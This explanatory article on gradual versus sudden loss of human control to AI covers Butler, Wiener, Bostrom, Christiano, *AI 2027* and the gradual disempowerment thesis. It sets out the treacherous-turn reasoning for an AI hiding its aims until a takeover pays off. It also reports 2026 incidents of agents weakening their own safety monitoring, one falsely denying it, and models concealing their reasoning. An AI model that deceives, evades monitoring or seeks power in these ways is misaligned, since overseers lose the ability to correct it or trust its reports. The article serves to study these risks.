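# Gradual loss of human control through everyday use of AI

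## What it means to lose control, slowly or suddenly

Gradual loss of control is a possible result of the spread of artificial intelligence (AI), in which people's ability to steer important outcomes shrinks over many small steps. A company might let software screen its job applicants, or a voter might ask a chatbot which candidate to prefer. Neither choice is alarming on its own, but the worry is that a very large number of them could together erode people's control. Most accounts of AI catastrophe instead describe a sudden loss of control through one short, decisive event, such as a takeover by an AI system.

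Full statements of the gradual version are recent. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that ordinary adoption of AI could lead to loss of control without any system plotting it. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) describes smaller harms that build up until society collapses. By October 2026 the idea had reached the general news. CBS News, in *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026), cited a researcher who called it "a civilization-scale problem".

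### The terms

Delegation means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision that a person used to handle. A parent who has a chatbot plan the week's dinners, and then buys what is on the list, has delegated the planning. The parent could delegate less by only asking for ideas, or more by having an AI agent (a system that takes actions over many steps) also fill the basket, pay and book the delivery.

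Oversight is the ability of people to see what a system does, judge it, and correct or stop it. A shopkeeper who reads an AI assistant's replies to customers before they go out, and rewrites the bad ones, is exercising oversight. People can have some parts of this ability and lack others. A shopkeeper who can switch the assistant off but never sees its replies can't tell when to switch it off.

"Control" can mean two things. Nominal control is formal authority over a system or institution, whether or not orders have any effect. Effective control is the ability to change what the system or institution actually does. The chair of a residents' association may have nominal control of the building's heating, while the caretaker has effective control as the only person with the password to the boiler software. In a well-run organisation, the same people usually have both kinds of control. But people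 can lose effective control while keeping their titles and votes, so a gradual loss of control could leave every constitution and company charter unchanged.

Misaligned AI pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. For example, a tutoring program is misaligned if its makers wanted it to teach algebra but it gives pupils the answers because that gets better ratings.

Power-seeking AI acts to gain or keep influence for its own ends. A household assistant would qualify if it talked its owner out of changing to a rival product so that it could stay in use. (If the manufacturer had programmed the sales talk, the manufacturer would be the one seeking influence.) The usual reason to expect such behaviour is what philosophers call instrumental convergence. Kasirzadeh describes this as the thesis that very different final goals share some useful intermediate steps, such as staying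 in operation and acquiring resources. On this account, an AI system could seek power without wanting it for its own sake, because power would help it achieve another goal. Misalignment is a broader category that also includes systems that don't seek influence, such as the tutoring program.

Disempowerment, in a definition close to that of Kulveit and colleagues, is the state in which people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes. An old man whose children hold his bank cards and car keys is disempowered on a small scale, even if they still ask him at dinner what he would like to do. In debates about AI, the word usually refers to humanity as a whole. Disempowerment is the end state that loss of control might lead to, though that process could stop partway.

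### Why delegation alone is not loss of control

Someone who hires an accountant delegates the arithmetic, the reading of tax law and often the judgement about which expenses to claim. The client still controls their finances, because they can ask how the accountant arrived at a figure, object to it, or dismiss the accountant and file a corrected return. This suggests that a test of control over any delegated decision is whether the people it affects, or someone acting for them, can understand, contest and reverse it.

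Each part of the test can fail by itself. Understanding fails when neither the client nor any independent expert can work out where the figure came from. A job applicant rejected by a screening program may get a clear explanation but have nobody to send an objection to, so the applicant can understand the decision but not contest it. Reversal is the part most likely to weaken unnoticed, since people seldom try it until they need it. The client may keep the right to dismiss the accountant long after throwing out the paper records, forgetting how the books work, and seeing every other firm in town move to the same software. That right is nominal control, and how much effective control remains depends on how much money, time and relearning it would take to use it.

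The test requires that someone outside the system understands it well enough to judge it, but not that everyone does. Patients do not understand anaesthesia, yet they have not lost control of medicine, because other doctors, and regulators who can consult those doctors, understand it well enough to judge the anaesthetist. Some acts, such as an amputation or a missile launch, cannot be undone. In those cases, people must still be able to change who decides next time and under what rules.

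A harder problem is that people may be unable to reverse a choice collectively even when each of them could reverse it individually. One firm can take its purchasing back from an AI system and pay somewhat more for slower work, but it may not survive if all its competitors keep using AI. Kulveit and colleagues give this competitive pressure much weight. The systems would then stay in place across the industry, even though every manager could truthfully say that theirs can be removed at any time.

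By late 2026 people were delegating to AI on a very large scale. OpenAI put ChatGPT's weekly users above 1.2 billion in early December, up from 900 million in February, with more than 100 million of them paying, as the Chinese news site DoNews reported in *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*. AI laboratories also delegate much of their own work to these systems. At Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, Claude wrote more than 80% of the code added to the production codebase as of May 2026, up from low single digits in February 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The company also says Claude directs projects, leading 26% of its AI research and development work, as Campbell (2026) reported in September in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. At Google, AI generated 75% of new code as of April, up from 50% the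 previous autumn, with engineers approving the result, as EconoTimes reported in *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). These figures measure delegation. They can't establish whether people have effective control, such as whether the approving engineers would catch a bad change and could still undo it a year later.

### Speed and intent

Humans could lose control to AI quickly or slowly, and with or without any AI system trying to make it happen. Speed and intent are independent, so there are four possible combinations. People often conflate the two, as in the familiar picture of a machine uprising, where hostile machines take control quickly.

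| | An AI system seeks power | No AI system seeks power |
|---|---|---|
| **Sudden loss** | An AI system that has hidden its aims from its developers copies itself beyond their reach, disables the networks that people would use to stop it, and holds decisive power within days. | Rival states put automated systems in charge of answering an attack. A false alarm sets them off, and the war is over before any officer can intervene. |
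| **Gradual loss** | AI advisers in thousands of offices tilt their advice a little each year towards more access and larger budgets for AI systems, until nobody is in a position to overrule them. | Firms, ministries and households hand over one job after another because AI does it better or more cheaply. After some decades, what people want has little effect on what the economy or the state does. |

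The conventional scenario is a sudden loss of control to a power-seeking system. Kasirzadeh uses the term "decisive" hypothesis for the more general view that catastrophe would arrive as an abrupt, large-scale event. Kulveit and colleagues are concerned with gradual loss that doesn't require power-seeking. Sudden loss without power-seeking and gradual loss to a power-seeking system get less attention, though nothing in the definitions makes them less possible.

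Keeping the questions apart matters because people often take evidence on one as an answer to the other. Proof that AI systems have no tendency to seek power would rule out a takeover by scheming systems, but people could still gradually hand over control. Slow, steady progress in AI would make some sudden scenarios less likely, but it might give a gradual one enough time to unfold. The remedies also differ. A laboratory can test a model for hidden aims before releasing it, which helps against a scheming system but does very little to prevent a gradual loss of control through thousands of sensible purchasing decisions.

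The line between the table's rows is less sharp than it looks. It depends on whether people have time to notice a change, judge it and respond, so calendar time is only a rough guide. Three years is a much longer time for a software company than for a legislature. Some scenarios also cross from one row to the other. Kasirzadeh's own "accumulative" hypothesis has a slow phase of mounting weakness, followed by a trigger event that turns the weakness into collapse.

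### Butler and Wiener

The worry about losing control slowly is the older of the two in this history. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter by the writer Samuel Butler under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated machines as a new kingdom of life that had already developed from the lever to the steamship Great Eastern. He proposed that usefulness to people determines which machines survive, as natural selection does among animals. On this view, people are breeding their own successors by improving machines daily, and they want each improvement.

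The argument in Butler's letter does not require hostile machines. His machines are free of greed and ambition, live in "a state of perpetual calm", and gain ground "day by day" because more people spend their working lives tending and developing them. This is a nearly pure case of gradual loss of control without power-seeking. Butler expected people to become to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and probably to be better off than in their wild state, since the machines would depend on them for repair and reproduction. The letter thus separates losing control from coming to harm, and an argument that people will lose control does not by itself show that they will be harmed.

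Butler ended by demanding that people destroy every machine at once, and said that anyone who called this impossible would prove that "the mischief is already done". It is hard to say how seriously he meant the demand. His argument about impossibility is an early version of the reversibility test, and it is too strict. People could not give up farming or clean water either, but they still decide what to plant and who runs the water supply. People can depend on a technology and still control it, as long as they can change the particular decisions it makes or shapes.

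Nearly a century later, when computers existed, the mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), took up Butler's prediction. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued against the belief that people can always interfere with a machine they have made. His counterexample was a program that played checkers. It adjusted the weights it gave to different features of a position by reviewing the record of past games, and after 10 to 20 hours of play it could beat the person who had programmed it. That person had written every rule of the learning procedure but could no longer foresee the program's moves.

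Wiener's argument requires only that a machine be faster than people, not cleverer. People may eventually work out why a machine did what it did, but "such criticism may be ineffective until long after it is relevant". A driver who sees a wall too late will hit it even if the brake works. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, in which patients with sound muscles can be unable to stand because they receive no signals about where their limbs are. In the same way, people may have every means of stopping a machine but lack the information they need to know that they should. In the terms used here, they keep nominal control but lose effective control because of timing alone.

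Wiener's most serious example is a learning machine that decides when to push the button in a nuclear war. Its makers would have to train it on war games, because fighting enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the games' scoring differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win on points in a war the country did not survive. Control would be lost suddenly, without the machine seeking power. Wiener was mainly concerned with this kind of loss, in which a machine's action is too fast and too final for anyone to step in. In a milder and slower example, a bottle factory programmed for maximum output keeps producing until unsold stock bankrupts the owner, who should have halted production six months earlier.

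In one passage, Wiener wrote that people want a slave to be both intelligent and obedient, but that complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together. He reasoned that a clever Greek slave must often have ended up directing a less intelligent Roman master. Similarly, he thought that as machines improve, the dominance Butler foresaw comes gradually nearer. This is the closest either writer came to describing a gradual loss of control to a servant with wishes of its own, though Wiener offered it as an analogy and did not say machines would have such wishes.

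Wiener's main advice was that before people start a machine they cannot interrupt, they should be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want. That advice fits the war machine and the bottle factory, but it helps little in the situation Butler's letter describes, where the machines do what people built them to do and gain ground because they do it well.

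## The case that control would be lost suddenly

Wiener feared a machine that acts before anyone can intervene. In the best-known modern argument, the machine also has a goal that gives it a reason to prevent intervention, and the argument's proponents mostly expect control to be lost quickly. The philosopher Toby Ord includes this suddenness in his definition of a catastrophe. In a passage of *The Precipice* (2020) that Kasirzadeh quotes, he takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event", which excludes a series of events that are bad only when added up. An existential catastrophe, which ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, must then be "the decisive moment of human history".

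A definition can't settle how control would be lost. If humanity lost control gradually over forty years, either Ord's definition would not cover the case or someone would have to pick a single year in which humanity failed. The case for expecting a short, decisive event has to rest on an argument about how very capable AI systems would behave.

### Why trouble would come late

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, raised the argument informally, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it systematically. It starts from the claim that intelligence and goals are independent, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis. A system can be extremely good at getting results without pursuing the ones its makers intended. Bostrom's well-known example is a superintelligence (a system far more capable than people) whose only goal is to make paperclips.

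The next step is instrumental convergence, the idea that a system with almost any goal does better if nobody can switch it off and if it has more raw material. To the paperclip maker, people are both a threat to its operation and a source of atoms. Kasirzadeh also cites an older example, credited to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, in which a machine told to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, takes over the Earth's resources to build computers. The Axios reporter Mills (2026) writes in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that an Anthropic mathematician has since presented a proof of the hypothesis made with an unreleased version of Claude. No such takeover occurred, but this is only weak evidence against the argument, which concerns systems that could take the resources and would gain by it.

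On this argument, the loss would be sudden because a system too weak to beat its developers has good reason to hide its aims until it is stronger. The developers would retrain or delete it if it showed its aims, but will give it more to do if it works well. Bostrom called the eventual change of behaviour the "treacherous turn". Suppose that, measured by its own goal, a system would get 100 units from taking control, 30 from continuing to serve, and nothing if people caught it trying to take control. Trying is worthwhile only when the chance of success is above 30%. The system would therefore behave just as well at a 29% chance as at a 5% chance, and anyone judging by its conduct would see no trend.

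In *What failure looks like* (2019), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano reaches a similar point from the way developers train AI. Training keeps whatever scores well, and he argues that a system seeking influence would also score well, because that is how it would gain influence. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem straightforward, then seeming straightforward is the best strategy for such a system. Christiano did not claim to know how often training would produce systems like this. One reason to worry is that many goals lead to influence-seeking, while the intended goal is a narrow target. But developers improve models by small changes, and they might get one that roughly does the right thing before influence-seeking is sophisticated enough to improve a model's score.

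Engineers usually learn from failures, but here the first failure that matters could also be the last, so Yudkowsky concludes that the safety method has to work on the first critical try.

To estimate how likely this outcome is, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith split the argument into six premises, from whether such systems will be feasible to whether their power-seeking would permanently disempower humanity, and multiplied the probabilities he gave them. In 2021 he put the chance at about 5% by 2070, and he later raised it to more than 10%. People can therefore take the argument very seriously and still think the outcome probably won't happen.

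### Why everyday delegation matters less on this view

If the argument is right, the number of schools and insurers that have adopted AI makes little difference. A system that far outclasses people can get what it needs by persuading them, paying them or breaking in, without waiting decades for institutions to adopt it. Faster progress also leaves less time for adoption. Christiano expected that with fast enough progress the same basic problems would arise "within an AI lab rather than across the world". A country that kept AI out of its courts and hospitals could still lose control to a model running in one company's data centre.

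Christiano's essay mainly described slower failures, including one in which long dependence on AI ends in a sudden collapse. By November 2026, however, he thought AI could take over within 6 to 12 months and wanted a pause until alignment and security were much better, according to *Quickly, There's No Time* by the AI commentator Mowshowitz (2026).

A 2026 hack shows on a small scale how a model can affect people who never adopted it. OpenAI announced that its models had carried out a self-directed hack into another company, Hugging Face, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Mills adds that the models were unreleased. The hack was far from a loss of control over anything important, but it counts against the idea that a model is harmless until customers get it. Anthropic makes the same point about its own systems, telling Mills that "keeping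 a model internal doesn't make it safe".

If an AI company's own model writes and checks its code and helps to train the next model, a system with hidden aims would already have most of the access it needed to take control. On this view, the share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes is more worrying than ChatGPT's billion users.

### *AI 2027*

The most detailed worked example is *AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and Scott Alexander. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose models are called Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. It has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". These are the main steps of the race version.

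| Date in the story | What happens | Kind of step |
|---|---|---|
| 2025–2026 | Consumers let agents order food and add up expenses. OpenBrain uses Agent-1 in its own research, and its algorithms improve 50% faster. | Routine delegation |
| Early 2027 | Every OpenBrain researcher becomes the manager of an AI team. Agent-3 takes over the coding, and Agent-2 helps people to check it. | Routine delegation |
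| June 2027 | Managers increasingly follow Agent-3's advice on strategy, because its record on short-term decisions is good. | Routine delegation |
| September 2027 | Agent-4, which is better than any human at AI research, has aims that conflict with OpenBrain's and conceals them. | Hidden intent |
| October 2027 | Researchers find signs of this. A committee from the company and the government votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. | The last clear chance to stop |
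| From November 2027 | Agent-4 builds a successor that serves Agent-4's aims. | Decisive break |
| 2030 | A later system kills nearly everyone. | Result of the break |

Up to the summer of 2027, everything would look the same if the systems were honest. OpenBrain's staff hand over work because the AI does it well, and the checking too because people need several days to double-check what Agent-3 does in one. Their tests don't help much, because Agent-3's conduct fits the hypothesis that it is biding its time as well as the hypothesis that it has absorbed its rules. Without specific evidence of anything worse, most of the staff who know about the model assume that it has absorbed the rules.

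In AI 2027, the delegation that puts human control at risk takes place inside one company, OpenBrain. OpenBrain also releases a cheaper model to the public in July 2027, and 10% of Americans come to consider an AI a close friend, but the company's oversight committee would face the same vote without these developments. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down, so Ord's "decisive moment" would be the meeting where the committee's ten members vote.

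After the vote, though, the story resembles the gradual account more than its reputation suggests. The successor spends months advising officials, who give it more autonomy because its advice is excellent. The killing comes more than two years after people lose any real chance of control, and an observer in 2028 would see wealth rising and people willingly delegating to AI. The loss is still sudden because the critical period lasts a few months and a system works towards the outcome throughout.

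In AXRP's interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving a probability of "maybe 10% or 20%" to the kind of goal that the scenario assigns to its AIs, and said that any single guess about an AI's exact goal is unlikely to be right. The argument depends less on the exact goal than on whether most of the alternatives would also make power useful. If many of them would not, the low probability is a serious weakness.

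The group, now called the AI Futures Project, has moved its forecast dates both earlier and later. When it published the scenario in April 2025, it considered the year in the title the most likely one, though its members' medians were somewhat later. Lifland's median for an AI that outperforms the best human coders was 2030. When newspapers reported in January 2026 that the forecasts had moved later, the group replied in *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* that the articles contained substantial errors. That month it also published a variant of the scenario, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), in which OpenBrain has two rivals only a month behind it.

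The forecast dates then moved closer. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put real progress at roughly 70–90% of the scenario's speed and listed some misses. The group saw no sign that China had merged its AI projects, which the scenario had predicted by mid-2026, and a survey measure of how much the public thinks about AI had not risen as predicted. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announced in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. They recommend such a slowdown and want to delay superintelligence to 2040, as Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*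 (2026) reported in July.

These revisions are nearly all about speed. A forecast of when AI will do research provides very little evidence about whether it will hide its aims, so Kokotajlo and colleagues could be right about 2027 even if they are wrong about Agent-4.

### The evidence from 2026

People who expect a sudden loss of control cite reports from AI laboratories as evidence of hidden aims. In October, OpenAI described two incidents in which its agents weakened the company's safety monitoring. ABC News reported that in both incidents the agent considered whether the safeguards should stay in place, then took routine instructions as permission to weaken them. One agent later falsely told its user that it had not weakened them.

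OpenAI's more innocent reading is that this may be "benign" over-persistence, which roughly means continuing a task past limits the agent should have respected. The company also said that it had no "satisfying explanation" yet. The innocent reading fits the account, in which both agents were doing ordinary work and nothing shows that either weakened monitoring for a later purpose. The false denial is harder to fit, although a model can misreport its work without a plan behind it. In the terms used here, the agents were misaligned, but whether they were power-seeking is unknown. It would help to know whether agents still weaken monitoring when doing so doesn't advance their task. OpenAI says it is building tests for a general tendency to evade monitoring.

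A month later Mills reported that, according to more than two dozen sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be released safely. The sources said these models had been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests, and the most advanced ones had shown signs of concealing their reasoning. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want companies to stop training new models. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it "may slow down or hold back".

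If accurate, this report is the more important of the two, because concealed reasoning is close to what the argument predicts. It is also harder to assess, because the sources are anonymous and staff can be right that a model is hard to control without knowing why. A model that cheats on tests to get a better score and hides the cheating would also alarm staff, even if it had no goal beyond the score.

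### The missing long-term aims

The main objection is that no deployed system has shown stable, long-term aims like Agent-4's. Models cheat and misreport, but nobody has caught one pursuing the same hidden goal over months. People use these systems on an enormous scale, and most of the behavior they see is helpful.

People who hold this view reply that they would expect helpfulness either way, at least from a system able to understand its position. They add that today's models may be too weak or too short-sighted to have such aims, and that developers are now training them on longer tasks with more independence. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a November 2026 debate hosted by the podcaster Patel (2026), one of the main disagreements between Kokotajlo and the researcher Ege Erdil was over how much it matters that current systems seem pretty nice, when future ones will far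 outnumber and outthink people. Erdil put the chance that an intelligence explosion (AI rapidly speeding up its own development) would produce AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029 at around 20%, and Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

This reply means that good behaviour can't support the theory, because the theory fits good behaviour as well as bad. A system may also have reason not to wait. If its developers will replace it in a few months, it gets little from continued service, so even a slim chance of success could be worth taking. If hidden long-term aims were common in current models, some of those models should already have made clumsy bids for power and failed. Proponents of the theory can answer that a system might wait if it expected its successors to share its goals, or that some of the 2026 incidents were early, confused bids of this kind, but nobody has shown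 either to be true.

Much therefore depends on how long AI systems stay capable enough to have such aims but not capable enough to hide them. Developers will probably catch several bad systems and learn from them if that period lasts for years, but they may get only one ambiguous warning if it lasts for weeks. In *AI 2027*, the period is short. Researchers find signs of what Agent-4 is doing, but the evidence is circumstantial, a Chinese competitor is two months behind, and the committee votes to carry on.

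## The case that control would be lost through ordinary adoption

The committee in *AI 2027* at least gets to vote. In the argument of Kulveit and colleagues, no such meeting takes place, and every AI system may be doing what its users asked. People lose influence because employers, governments and media companies gradually stop needing them. The group published the argument in January 2025, and a version for ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, followed in July as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It rests on six claims:

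1. Economies, states and cultures now serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People influence these systems in two ways. They steer them deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy, and they also supply the work and thought that the systems need to run at all.
3. As AI replaces human work and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
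4. Some of these systems already reward results that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems affect one another, so a loss of influence over one can lead to losses in the others.
6. If people lose influence over enough of them at once, the result could be permanent disempowerment, which the group counts as an existential catastrophe.

### Why institutions have needed people

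A government that wants tax revenue needs people who earn money, which gives it a reason to keep them healthy and educated. It also needs clerks to carry out its orders and soldiers to defend it. A firm needs staff and paying customers, and a television channel needs viewers. These needs exist whether or not ministers and owners are kind. Kulveit and colleagues think this reliance on people has protected them, alongside elections and consumer choice, and that its importance is easy to miss because no society has ever been without it.

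People who are needed also have power because they can refuse. A president who orders the army to clear a square needs several thousand soldiers to obey, and some of them may not. With drones, the president would need only a few operators to obey.

David Duvenaud, one of the paper's authors, said in a 2025 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." He argued that Western states have treated people well for the past 200 or 300 years because freedom and private property were the best recipe for growth. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since taken a similar position, writing in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that democracy is "ultimately backstopped" by the idea that the economy cannot run without the population.

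Duvenaud mentions North Korea as a country whose people plainly have almost no say in their government. The example fits this argument poorly, because the North Korean state needs farm workers and soldiers as much as any other state does, yet treats them terribly. Being needed is therefore not enough to protect people. People in richer countries may have been protected because employers and rulers needed skilled, willing workers, who produce less under coercion. If so, the protection could weaken long before AI can do every job. AI would only have to do the jobs that require education and initiative, which are the ones language models have started with.

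Retired people pose the opposite difficulty. Many states spend heavily on pensioners whose work they no longer need, because pensioners vote and nearly everyone with a job expects to grow old. Votes can evidently protect people who do no paid work. But pensioners live among workers, often their own children, and belong to the same political parties. No country has yet shown that votes would still protect people if almost nobody's work were needed.

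### How the economy would stop needing people

The first pressure is competition. Duvenaud gives the example of a hospital in a world where machines are better surgeons than humans. Even if everyone there likes human surgeons, putting one in charge of an operation would look as irresponsible as handing the scalpel to a visiting child.

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models a case in which competing firms would replace workers with AI even against their collective interest. Each of several identical firms chooses what fraction of its workers to replace. Workers are also customers, so if nothing replaces their lost wages, layoffs at any one firm reduce sales at all of them. The firm that automates keeps the whole saving but bears only part of the lost demand.

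Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are ten firms and that replacing one worker saves a firm $50,000 but costs the ten together $60,000 in lost profit, split evenly. A firm that does this alone loses $6,000 and comes out $44,000 ahead. If all ten do it, each saves $50,000 but loses $60,000, ending up $10,000 worse off. In the model, the firms foresee this loss but automate anyway, because each gains by automating whatever the others do. A voluntary agreement to stop would fail because each member would gain by breaking it. The model deliberately leaves out much of a real economy, and the problem would be less severe if the owners of AI companies spent their new income as freely as the workers had.

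AI labour is also easy to copy. Training a surgeon takes more than a decade and produces one surgeon. A company that has trained a model to do a job can run as many copies as it has chips for, and can improve them all at once. In the past, workers replaced by machines could move to work that machines couldn't do, and a shortage of people for the new work raised their pay. If AI can learn the new work too, copies will fill the shortage.

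Economists' standard reply is the law of comparative advantage. Even if AI is better than people at everything, its lead will be much larger in some tasks than in others, so it makes economic sense to use AI where its lead is largest and leave the rest to people. Duvenaud and Amodei both accept this in principle, but answer that small costs of dealing with people could cancel the gain. If a person can do $4 worth of work in an hour, but briefing, insuring and waiting for that person costs $5, nobody will offer the job even at a wage of zero. Duvenaud points out that employers don't hire 12-year-olds who would work for a dollar an hour, though the law also forbids it. The argument holds only if the gap in ability is very large, and Amodei has in mind AI that is thousands of times more productive than people.

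Investment in human skill would probably fall well before that. Duvenaud expects investors to ask why they should fund universities when they could expect a better return from machines. Students and parents could reason the same way. Each cut would leave people less able to compete with AI, which would make the next cut easier to justify.

### The state and culture

A government that raises most of its revenue from AI companies has less reason to care whether its citizens are productive. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) compares such a government to rentier states, which live off oil or other resources instead of their citizens' work. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) recounts that the writers Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine call the AI version the "intelligence curse", after the resource curse. This is the hypothesis that states rich in natural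 resources tend to do worse on democracy, development and civil liberties.

The comparison with oil-rich countries is useful, but the token-tax paper overstates it. The paper says that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty, but most Saudis and Omanis live fairly comfortably, though they have little say in who governs them. Norway is also rich in oil and is thoroughly democratic, but it was a democracy before it found the oil. The order seems to matter, which supports the paper's advice to pass taxes on AI before governments lose their reason to share the proceeds.

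Duvenaud also expects politics to become less stable. People whose only income is a state payment could get richer only by campaigning for a larger one, and they would have plenty of time to do it. Governments under that pressure might start to see wide political participation as a threat, and those that limited it might gain an advantage over those that didn't. This is speculation, though every step follows from incentives that politicians already know well.

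The claims about culture, which Duvenaud credits mainly to Kulveit, are the most original and the hardest to test. In the past, groups whose beliefs kept them from feeding, defending or reproducing themselves tended to disappear. Duvenaud's example is the Cathars, a medieval Christian sect that rejected violence and sex. Cultures therefore had to keep people alive and working. Tom Davidson, who criticises other parts of the paper in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), calls this a great point. Once a society can prosper without its people's work, a culture that is bad for them won't necessarily make it fail. AI systems would also write much of what people read, talk to them for hours a day and exchange ideas with one another, so songs, jokes and moral fashions could spread without many people liking them first.

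### How one loss leads to another

People who lose influence in one place usually make up for it with influence they have elsewhere. Mistreated workers can turn to unions and parliament. Voters whose government lies to them can turn to newspapers, and readers of bad newspapers can pay for better ones. Kulveit and colleagues worry that AI would weaken all these sources of influence at about the same time. People without wages would have less money for parties and newspapers. Politicians would then hear more from AI companies than from voters, and the resulting laws would make it easier to replace the workers who still have jobs.

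It's not clear where such a spiral would start. *Memetic Capture* (2026) puts culture first, because culture is where people form the values they later use to govern the economy and the state. It says that recommendation algorithms on social media have already shifted elections and eroded trust in institutions, but the only work it cites for this is from 2014, so it can't cover more recent effects. Amodei starts with money instead. AI data centres account for a substantial part of US economic growth, which ties the government's political interests to the financial interests of technology companies. Amodei already sees the effects in companies' reluctance to criticise the government and in the government's opposition to regulation. These are signs of economic weight turning into political influence, but they don't show that this influence will make the original problem worse, which a spiral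 would require.

### Christiano's earlier version

Christiano described a related failure in 2019, in the first part of *What failure looks like*. His argument starts from the difference between goals that are easy to measure and goals that aren't. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but they can't use trial and error to help Bob find out whether Alice deserves his vote, because no quick result shows whether they succeeded. Christiano's other examples include reducing reported crimes versus reducing actual crime, and increasing wealth on paper versus increasing actual control over resources.

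Machine learning works by trial and error on an enormous scale, so it helps far more with goals that are easy to measure than with the harder-to-measure goals they stand in for. Suppose a city tells an AI system to reduce reported burglaries. The system might begin by improving street lighting. When that stops working, it could lower the number further by making the report form longer and more confusing. Christiano expects people to notice such tricks and correct the measure for a while. But as the systems grow more complex, people need AI to design the corrections too, and they have to judge that AI by some other measurable result.

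In this scenario, people may never agree that things have gone wrong. Companies report good profits, police forces report that residents feel safe, and "people really will be getting richer for a while". When investors try to use their wealth to change something, the advisers around them make them believe they have succeeded. A state that slows its adoption of AI falls behind economically and militarily.

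Christiano offered this scenario as what would happen if AI systems are misaligned. In their 2025 paper, Kulveit and colleagues make the stronger claim that people could lose control even with aligned ones. Duvenaud's example is short, addictive video. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it, and its makers know it's not good for the people watching, but a maker who switches to long educational films loses the audience. Giving every maker a loyal AI assistant wouldn't change which videos make money.

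The paper also explains why institutions have served people reasonably well, which Christiano mostly took for granted. His remedy would be better measures and better-behaved AI, but neither would restore a government's need for its citizens.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people could lose economic power. Relative disempowerment means that people's share of wealth and influence shrinks, though they may be better off than before. Absolute disempowerment means that they can no longer be sure of getting even what they need to live.

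When people's share of a growing economy falls, their relative loss can become an absolute one, starting with things whose supply is fixed. If an economy grows from 100 units to 1,000 while the share going to people falls from 60% to 12%, their income doubles from 60 to 120. But the income of those bidding against them rises from 40 to 880. If data centres and power plants then drive the price of land up fourfold, people's doubled income buys half as much land as before.

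Current evidence fits the relative kind. Workers' share of national income has been falling in industrialised countries. Using data from twelve of them, *Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) estimates that further automation would reduce that share again but raise average wages. Higher wages would improve living standards, and voters are unlikely to resist a change that raises their pay. However, the average doesn't show what happens to people who lose their jobs, and the estimate concerns further automation from today's level.

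*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) models what happens close to full automation. In its main example, total labour income becomes proportional to the product of the margin that remains for human labour and a term for the productivity of the surrounding economy. Labour income therefore collapses only if the margin shrinks faster than productivity grows. If the margin fell from 10% to 1% while the productivity term rose twentyfold, labour income would double. In this model, near-total automation wouldn't necessarily make people poor.

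*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) notes, however, that people could stay numerous and prosperous while permanently losing influence over where civilisation is heading. It counts the loss as permanent only if people have no realistic way to regain that influence.

### An invented example: purchase orders

A hypothetical firm uses an AI system to prepare 10,000 purchase orders a month. Reading them all would take 20 reviewers, each of whom can read 500 orders a month and costs $5,000, or $10 per order. One order in 200 contains a mistake that costs the firm $500 if nobody catches it, and reviewers catch every mistake in the orders they read. Reading an order therefore costs $10 and saves the firm $2.50 on average.

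| Share read | Orders read | Reviewers needed | Cost of reviewers | Cost of missed mistakes | Total per month | Saved by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10,000 | 20 | $100,000 | $0 | $100,000 | – |
| 40% | 4,000 | 8 | $40,000 | $15,000 | $55,000 | $45,000 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 2 | $10,000 | $22,500 | $32,500 | $22,500 |
| 2% | 200 | 0.4 | $2,000 | $24,500 | $26,500 | $6,000 |

Every step saves money, even after the firm has paid for the mistakes it misses. After the first cut, eight people still know the suppliers well enough to spot a padded invoice, but only two do after the second. If each experienced reviewer can train two newcomers in six months, the firm could go from two reviewers to six, then to 18, and have a full team again within a year and a half.

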